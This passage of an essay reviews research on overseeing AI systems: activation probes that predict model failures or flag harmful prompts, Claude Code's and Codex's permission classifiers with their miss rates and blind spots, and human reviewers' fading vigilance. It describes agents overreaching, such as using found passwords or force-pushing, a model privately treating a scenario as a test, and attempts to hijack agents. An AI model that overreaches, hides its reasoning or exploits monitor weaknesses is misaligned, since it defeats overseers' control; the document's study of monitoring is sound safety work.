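Demand scales describe a task, and uncertainty estimates use the probabilities a model assigns to words. A probe uses the model's internal activations, which no person can read. If the activations contain a warning that appears nowhere else, a statistical monitor has an advantage over even the most careful human reader. Researchers disagree about how often activations contain such warnings.

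### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, which researchers call an activation vector or hidden state. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each vector. To build a probe, a developer runs the model on many questions and records the vector h at one layer and one position, such as the last token before the answer begins. The developer labels each case 1 if the answer was a failure and 0 if it was a success, then fits a weight for every number in h (together called w) and a constant b:

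P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The logistic function on the right turns that sum, plus b, into a probability. Suppose h had only two numbers, and the fit gave w = (1.2, −0.8) and b = 0.4. A question with h = (0.5, 2.0) has a total of 0.6 − 1.6 + 0.4 = −0.6, so its chance of failure is 35%. A question with h = (2.0, 0.5) has a total of 2.4 and a 92% chance of failure.

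A probe has thousands of weights and can easily memorise its training questions, so the fitting procedure usually penalises large weights. The developer repeats the fit at several layers, keeps the layer that predicts best on held-out questions, and measures the AUROC on a third set of questions. A simpler method needs no fitting and uses the difference between the average vector of the failures and the average vector of the successes as w.

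Burgess could name the 21 facts in his parole score, whereas nobody chose the 3,584 numbers and most have no obvious meaning.

Some probes use a small neural network instead of the weighted sum. *Grounding Probes* (2026) explains that a linear probe can recover only what the activations already encode in a simple form, while a probe with several layers may compute the answer itself. This difference matters to researchers who want to know what a model represents, but a company that only wants warnings can use whichever probe predicts better on new cases.

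Probes themselves need very little computation. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted the probes in *No Answer Needed* in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, although running the models and recording the activations took about 160 hours on graphics processors. Applying a linear probe to one activation vector from Qwen2.5-7B takes 3,584 multiplications, while the model needs roughly seven billion for each token. The main obstacle is that only whoever runs a model can read its activations, so customers of a commercial model usually have to rely on its developer.

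### Warnings before the first word

Lugoloobi and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested probes on open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the last few tokens of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and labelled each question by whether the model went on to succeed. Success could mean a right answer on a single try, a right majority among five answers, or at least one right answer in five. For comparison, they also fitted predictors that ignored the model and used only the question's length or the words in it. These are some of the AUROCs for maths, averaged over three sets of problems:

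| Model and type of success | Success rate | Linear probe | Words in question | Length of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, single try | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single try | 81% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, single try | 53% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, majority of five | 58% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The probe usually predicted much better, but in the third row question length was a better predictor than the model's activations. On programming problems, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.91 and were highest for two small coding models that solved only about 15% of the problems. The words of the problem alone were often nearly as informative there as the probes.

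The study also tests the common shortcut of judging how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for humans. About 4,000 of the maths problems came from a competition for secondary school students, with difficulty scores calculated from the students' results. These scores should measure human difficulty better than any one person's impression. Even so, the probe predicted the failures of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, better than these difficulty scores did at all three of the model's reasoning settings.

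Probes can also predict how hard people find a problem from the activations, and they do this better than they predict how often the model will solve it. A probe fitted to human difficulty ranked the problems in almost the same order as the exam results, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 (1 would be the same order). Probes fitted to the model's own success rate reached only 0.40 to 0.64. Part of the gap may come from the labels, because GPT-OSS-20B tried each problem only five times, so its measured success rate could take just six values.

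### Longer reasoning makes failures harder to foresee

GPT-OSS-20B has settings for low, medium and high reasoning, which determine how much it writes before answering. The probe got worse as the model got better. The table shows AUROCs for the majority of five answers on maths:

| Reasoning | Success rate | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Words in question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
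| Medium | 91% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a linear probe that flagged 10% of successes would catch about 42% of failures at the low setting and 22% at the high one. The non-linear probe recovers most of the loss, so Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the warning is still present at the high setting but in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up. But the non-linear probe predicted the success rate on the competition problems much less accurately than the linear one, with a rank correlation of 0.11 compared with 0.40.

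The high-setting figures are also uncertain. One of the three problem sets has only 30 questions, and the model got 28 of them right, so the AUROC on that set depends on two failures. The word-based predictor also declined, which suggests another explanation: the failures that remain after long reasoning are harder to predict from anything available at the start. A probe that reads only the prompt cannot use the thousands of tokens of reasoning that follow.

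A human monitor might judge whether the model will fail by how long it reasons. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the model wrote more on problems that people find hard, including many it reliably solved. They conclude that length reflects how hard a problem is for people more than how likely the model is to fail. But the model also succeeded less often on problems where it reasoned longer, so length still gives some warning of failure.

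Researchers can also apply the probe after the model has begun reasoning. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested two models with eight billion parameters on 1,500 maths problems. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84, while the best predictor based on word probabilities and length reached 0.59 a few tokens later. But half the problems were easy and half were hard, and one of the models solved 85% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones. As with the demand scales, this mixture raises the AUROC, which was 0.77 for the easy problems alone and 0.72 for the hard ones. David also limited each response to 512 tokens, so some of the failures were probably unfinished solutions.

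### Choosing a model by predicted success

A company that can predict failures may be able to avoid some by giving the question to a different model. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each of five options, two small models and the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B. For each question, their program picked the option with the highest value of

predicted chance of success − λ × cost

where cost runs from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much the operator cares about it. Take λ = 0.3, a small model with a cost of 0.1 and a large one with a cost of 1. On an easy question, with chances of success of 80% and 95%, the small model scores 0.77 and the large one 0.65, so the small model gets the question. On a hard question, with chances of 30% and 85%, the scores are 0.27 and 0.55, and the large model gets it.

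On MATH, a standard collection of competition-style problems, this routing matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. On the 30-question set, it matched the best accuracy for $1.15 instead of $1.75. These are among the better results from the many values of λ that the researchers tried, and an operator would have to choose λ in advance. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the probes sent questions to a small model that got 94.5% right for $0.34, while the most expensive option got 94.4% right for $2.40. The company could make that saving without predicting anything about individual questions, by using the small model for all of them.

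Even a fairly weak predictor can be useful for routing. If the probe underestimates the small model on an easy question, the company wastes a fraction of a cent. The same quality of prediction would be much less useful for deciding whether an agent may delete a database.

### Unfamiliar kinds of question

The probes for maths and code were fitted to labelled examples of the same kind of task they were tested on. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues instead fitted probes to trivia questions and applied them to other subjects. They used the difference-of-averages method on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and compared the probes with the models' stated confidence and with predictors that used only a numerical summary of the question's meaning.

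The best text-based predictor did slightly better than the probe on trivia, but the probe did best on other factual questions. Its AUROC was 0.10 to 0.22 higher than the best alternative's for the birth years of notable people, 0.05 to 0.18 higher for the countries of cities, and 0.04 to 0.15 higher for Olympic medals. The text-based predictors probably relied on which topics happened to be hard in the trivia set, much as the word-embedding predictor did in the study of demand scales. Some models answered "I don't know" without being instructed to, mostly on questions where the probe gave a low score.

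The probe's lead over the other methods was largest on simple sums such as 5 plus 2, at 0.28 to 0.39, but on the word problems of GSM8K all the methods were close to guessing. About 160 trivia training questions were enough for a useful probe on factual subjects, and 2,560 matched the full set of 48,540, but results on GSM8K stayed near chance at every size. The probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* did well after training on maths problems, so the activations do seem to contain information about failures in maths that a probe trained on trivia misses.

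Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, also found that error detectors based on internal activity carry over only between tasks that need similar skills. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, offer a geometric explanation. They computed the direction from wrong to right answers separately for science questions, school biology and questions that invite common misconceptions. In two of three small models, the directions were more than 80 degrees apart, so moving along one only slightly changed the position along another. An operator who wants to monitor several kinds of work may therefore need a separate set of labelled outcomes for each, as with actuarial tables.

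### What the probes detect

Right and wrong answers differ in many ways besides correctness, so a probe's success does not prove that models "know" when they are wrong, a claim that papers in this field often make. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes an early finding by Levinstein and Herrmann that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones failed on negated statements. A probe that responds to familiar combinations of words, for example, might give a high score to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

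A probe may also detect something real that was already in the model's output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, which was correct for half of them, but a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The model's output probabilities also separated them. The probability of "yes" relative to "no" was higher when the conclusion was valid, and this measure alone had an AUROC of 0.89. Requiring a higher relative probability before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy to 81%.

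The probe outperformed the model's own probabilities by 0.076 in this model, but by only 0.008 in one with eight billion parameters. Its advantage was larger on a task about short routes through a grid, which the small model could only partly follow. The probe scored 0.70 on that task, and the probabilities scored 0.59.

When the models wrote out their own conclusions, simple visible features of the answer predicted correctness better than the probes did. For a model with four billion parameters, ten such features, including length and format, achieved an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the activations. These models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which any reader could have noticed. Villuri and colleagues also found that careless labelling makes probes look good. Keyword matching counted 15.7% of the answers as correct, but stricter judges accepted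 5.5%, and a probe trained on the keyword labels partly learned to recognise an answer's style.

In October 2026, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, put the question in the form that matters most to a company, which is how much activations add to everything else it could use. Their comparison predictor combined the question, the text and format of the answer, token probabilities, and agreement between repeated samples. One task was to name the catalogue number of a security weakness or attack method, and an error meant inventing a number that did not exist. The other was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity. The AUROCs were:

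| Task and model | Everything except activations | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.002 |
| Catalogue numbers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.039 |

A probe can thus score well on its own yet add almost nothing to the other signals. On the catalogue task, the number Qwen gave was enough for an AUROC of 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. On multiple choice, however, activations alone slightly outperformed all the other signals combined, and adding them would raise the share of Llama's errors caught from about 40% to 48% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Reading activations also takes less compute than drawing repeated samples. The result is therefore stronger evidence against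 grand claims about hidden knowledge than against using probes.

There is reason to expect that probes will be limited in predicting errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved the prediction of correct answers by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, a gain within the noise. The paper contrasts this with predicting whether a model will refuse to answer. The model itself determines whether it refuses, so its activations must reflect that, but whether an answer is correct depends on facts about the world that the activations need not represent.

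Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that standard detectors fail on some false answers because these produce nearly the same internal activity as true ones, while other false answers form a separate cluster. They argue that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge. A model that answers "Sydney" because it has often met Sydney and Australia together might then show much the same internal activity as one that correctly answers "Canberra". *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that a probe missed failures more often when the model lacked the necessary ability than when it had come close to the right answer. A warning would be especially useful when the model lacks the ability.

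A probe can succeed without reading anything private to the model. *Masked by Consensus*, by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, compared probes that predict a model's correctness from its own activations with probes that use the activations of other models given the same question. On standard tests the two kinds of probe did equally well, perhaps because models tend to get the same questions right. This could help customers of closed models, who could run each question through an open model and probe that instead.

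### Removing the shortcuts

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried in November 2026 to keep probes from relying on superficial features. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained a probe to predict whether the added word was accurate. Both words followed right and wrong answers equally often. The length of an answer, taken by itself, therefore gave no clue to the label, and neither did the added word. They trained these probes and ordinary ones on trivia and tested them on two other sets of questions, HaluEval and PopQA, with the following AUROCs:

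| Test set and probe | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Trivia, added word | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| HaluEval, ordinary | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| HaluEval, added word | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| PopQA, ordinary | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| PopQA, added word | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The new probes did better in five of the six tests on unfamiliar questions, even though two of the three did worse on trivia. One would expect this pattern if ordinary probes pick up quirks of their training set. But the design does not rule out shortcuts, because a non-linear probe can combine two clues, such as the answer's length and the added word. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe could then predict that "True" is accurate after short answers and "False" after long ones, and it would be right 70% of the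 time without any information about the facts. The new probes also read the activations at a different position, after the added word, which may explain some of the improvement. An AUROC of 0.57 to 0.74 is still low for a monitor that has to work alone.

### Probes in production

Developers already use probes to detect harmful requests, which is easier in one respect than detecting false answers. A request for help with a cyberattack is in the prompt, whereas the truth of an answer may not be represented anywhere in the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind probes that Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini. The probes estimate whether a user's prompt seeks help with a cyberattack. If Gemini's help would be harmful, flagging the prompt counts as predicting a failure, because the warning comes before the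 model answers.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple probe averages its scores across all tokens, so a short harmful passage in a long document can barely affect the average. If 10 tokens score 5 and the other 9,990 score −1, the average is −0.99 and the prompt looks safe. Kramár and colleagues instead tried using the highest single score, or the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. Both designs worked much better on long prompts. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much.

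The best probes tested had about the same error rate as Gemini 2.5 Flash when it was instructed to classify the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error rate was lower than that of either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The error rate gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, as a company with many harmless users would want. None of the techniques did much to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts until one got through.

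Anthropic reported similar savings in computation on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025. A linear probe matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model at detecting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and it needed almost no extra computation. Anthropic also uses a probe to screen web content for its coding agent. McKenzie found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes identified high-stakes conversations about as well as medium-sized language models, using roughly a millionth of the computation. Because probes need so little computation, they make it feasible to check every message, which no company could afford to have people do.

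Some newer tools turn activations into sentences instead of scores. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, such a tool helped auditors examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed signs that the model was treating a scenario as a test, although the model had not written this in its reasoning. Auditors can weigh such a sentence along with other evidence, so these tools could give human monitors some information that previously only a program could use. However, the translation may be wrong, and a reader cannot check it against the raw numbers.

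## People and classifiers approving an agent's actions

In manual mode, a coding agent's user has to approve most commands before they run. This safeguard depends on the user reading the hundredth prompt of the day as closely as the first, and research on radar operators, pilots and security screeners suggests that few people can do that.

### Why people stop noticing

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how well people could watch for rare signals, as radar operators do. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. Performance on such tasks drops quickly, an effect called the vigilance decrement. According to *Underload on the Road*, a paper on partly automated driving, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which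 detection fell by 15% within half an hour of monotonous work.

People also respond more slowly to rare targets and miss more of them, and *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* reports that this effect grows with time on the task. Some researchers think this happens because sustained attention uses up mental resources, while others think boredom lets the mind wander. Either would make a developer approving commands more likely to miss a dangerous one. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the developer answers 100 a day, a dangerous one comes up about once every ten working days.

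People check reliable systems less, which makes the problem worse. Researchers call this complacency, and it affects experts as well as novices. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it failed more often, but still fewer than people doing the task manually. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators tend to overtrust systems that fail only once in 10 million hours of use. If coding agents follow the same pattern, users will get worse at catching an agent's remaining failures as it improves.

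A permission prompt, unlike Mackworth's dial, stops the work until the user answers. The user can't overlook it but can approve it without reading it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they have seen many times.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), asking how they handle permission prompts from agents. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. If people do this in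 practice, careless approval of routine prompts does little harm.

Reports of damage suggest that user review often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, and a few reports involved both problems. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

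Medicine has the same difficulty. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) warns against relying on doctors' watchfulness to make AI safe. Having people review more actions may even make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reached this conclusion by modeling a reviewer who gets tired, but it did not test real reviewers.

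### How Claude Code's classifier works

Anthropic designed the permission classifier in Claude Code's auto mode mainly to catch two kinds of failure. In one, the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. In the other, it makes an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as temporary.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files and edit most files in the project without a check, since the user can usually undo edits there. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

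In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's own explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removed the results of earlier actions, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. But without those results, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

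Anthropic also tried adding the explanations and results, which made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Removing the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions also receive the project's standing instructions and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, a list of what would be lost.

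The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a single yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic published these results on 25 March 2026:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
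| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it lets more of the dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because people who are constantly interrupted tend to turn the checks off.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because the classifier was tested on only 52 of these actions and missed about nine. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also can't show how the classifier compares with people, because Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Overreach that nobody noticed is therefore missing.

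In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes). The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project. Independent tests also find the most problems with consent. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that three products' checkers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions when the request did not state its limits.

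When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and usually looks for a safer route. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so one false alarm makes the next more likely. If false alarms were independent, they would rarely cause this switch. At a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would be extremely unlikely, and it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20.

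A user can also overrule a block by approving the action in the conversation, but for most dangerous actions the message has to be specific. Writing "you can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The agent takes most of its actions in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely, and a second model reviews requests to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user had to answer three questions instead of 720.

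OpenAI's reviewer also stopped 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. Anthropic's classifier was tested on real cases, so this result doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks actions users accept, but users approve nearly everything, so agreeing with them is weak evidence of good judgment.

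### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct comparison of people and the classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run even if the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands.

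The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that 800 were blocked only by the classifier and 6 only by the tester, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Blocking every command that either the classifier or a human reviewer objected to would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is six more than the classifier would have stopped without the 1,053 human reviewers.

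The testers also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, where a second check would have been most useful. They blocked only 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier caught. If the two sets of errors had been unrelated, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

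Early in a session, the testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Repeated prompts seem to have caused the drop, although the testers who got that far may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue during the session can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed about five in six even early on. Most of them must have arrived with the habit of approving, seen little reason to be careful, or failed to understand what the command would do.

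The classifier probably scored higher than people because it was more accurate rather than more cautious. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who blocked everything would have got a perfect score, and the studies of medical diagnosis showed that caution can produce a difference like this. But in ordinary use, people reject about 3% of permission prompts, while the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in the March test. These figures come from different people and different mixes of actions, but they suggest that the classifier catches far more dangerous actions without blocking more harmless ones.

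### Prompts and plans

According to the same announcement, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users don't read them. The figure alone is weak evidence of this, because if only 1 prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of what it reviews. The testers' failure to stop clearly dangerous commands is much better evidence of careless approval.

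Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual requests. The same people can evidently object when asked a different kind of question.

One reason may be that plans give people more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval methods in use and finds that plans and previews of file changes are the most informative. Most prompts in real products show a single line with a raw command, which is the least informative. Plans also come up less often, and they concern how to do the job, which the user has an opinion about. In a survey of 21 experienced users described in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in with their agent at key milestones.

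Experienced users seem to move their attention in this direction on their own. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that they turn on automatic approval more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often. So someone who approves fewer individual commands has not necessarily stopped supervising.

But the 39% doesn't show that people are good at finding dangerous plans. The option for rejecting a plan in Claude Code is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell Claude what to change, so someone who wants a different file name or a shorter plan would choose it too. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

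People may also accept an agent's judgment on larger questions more than they realise. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts use a coding agent to analyse a data set and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. At four points, the analysis could reasonably go two ways. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

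The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, when 50% would mean it had no influence. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when asked to justify their decisions, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Both options were defensible, so agreeing with the agent was not a mistake. But reviewers who are this easily steered may not provide an independent check when an agent recommends a bad option.

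### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live company database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

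Serious harm (severity 7 or more) that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones. The rate was higher in the manual sessions at every level of severity. These were real users with their own work at stake, which answers one objection to the experiment.

The comparison has a different weakness, because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones, so manual approval would be slightly safer. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions it flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier.

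Manual approval is also much looser in practice than its name suggests. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. For many people, the realistic alternative to a classifier is therefore very little review.

### Careless review and careful review

Anthropic had an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it reports that business customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. The developers of risk tools also tended to report better accuracy than independent researchers found. Anthropic both chose the dangerous commands and wrote the classifier's list of things to block, so the test may have favored the classifier. Still, such a bias would have to be very large to explain the gap between 14% and 89%.

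A bigger problem is that the testers were working on somebody else's code in an environment built for a study, where a bad command would do them no harm. A developer with a live database may read the prompts more carefully. Knowing they were being evaluated could instead have made the testers more careful than usual, but they had no reason to think the evaluation was about the prompts.

The experiment therefore measured the review that prompts normally get, and its results are weak evidence of how well a careful person would do. Anthropic made this distinction in March, when it called the classifier a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all checks but "arguably a regression" for those who examined every action. It has never published a miss rate for careful reviewers, so the size of any regression is unknown.

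The result also differs from those Meehl collected. The classifier is not an actuarial rule, and it had the user's messages and the earlier actions in a convenient form, while many testers probably took in little of the prompt in front of them. That probably caused most of the testers' errors, whereas Meehl's finding is about combining information. Kahneman and Klein's point about lapses of attention on nearly predictable tasks fits better, because recognising a clearly dangerous command is such a task.

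The classifier's advantage is therefore real but narrower than it looks. It checks every command equally closely, which people are unlikely to do even with good advice. But this consistency helps much less when a command's danger depends on something outside the conversation.

Attackers can look for a classifier's weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. According to Anthropic, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after changes based on some of the results. In a separate test of 720 attempts to hijack the agent, none succeeded in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with the checks turned off, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result.

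Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But its own experiment shows that a person who reviews database changes the way the testers reviewed their prompts will miss most of the dangerous ones. The advice therefore helps only if these reviews are rare and thorough enough to differ from routine approval prompts.

### An independent comparison

Few researchers outside the AI companies have tested people and a monitor on the same actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) did so with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

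One group of 34 approved or denied every action. For another group of 44, Claude Sonnet 5 had reviewed the actions in advance, allowing eight and referring the other ten to the participant. The ten included all seven cases of overreach and three actions that the tasks required. The middle row of the table shows what would have happened if the model had blocked those ten itself:

| | Overreach blocked | Necessary actions blocked |
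|---|---|---|
| People decide every action | 60% | 6% |
| Model blocks everything it flags | 100% | 27% |
| Model flags, people decide | 54% | 3% |

The model detected all the overreach, but the participants approved 46% of it. With the model's help, they did no better than the people who decided everything themselves. The prompts described each action neutrally and gave no recommendation, so participants may not have realised that the model had flagged the action. A prompt that explained why it was flagged might have worked better.

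The model's lead over people, 100% against 60%, is also less impressive than it looks, because the model was much more cautious. If people had blocked 27% of the necessary actions, as the model did, they would have caught about 88% of the overreach under the bell-curve assumption used earlier. That is roughly six of the seven cases, which is hard to distinguish from the model's result in such a small sample.

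Yan's participants blocked 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers blocked 14% of the dangerous commands. The two studies used different people and tasks, but research on vigilance would predict a difference in this direction. Yan's participants had only to supervise the assistant, and more than a third of their 18 plain-language prompts concerned overreach. Anthropic's testers were coding and saw one dangerous command among many routine ones.

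Yan had expected people to do better by setting rules in advance. A third group, of 35 people, chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only 40% of the overreach, less than either of the other groups.

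Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the people who decided every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call, their blocking rate rises from 60% to 68%. Yan counted the call as overreach because the tasks did not include it, but many travellers might welcome it.

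## What a person may know that the monitor does not

The fourth premise, that human monitors have no useful information that the statistical monitors lack, is false as stated. For example, only the traveller knows whether a call to the airport would be welcome. But people can know something extra and still make worse decisions with it. Researchers can find out whether the extra information helps by counting how often people are right when they go against a monitor's score.

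### The broken leg

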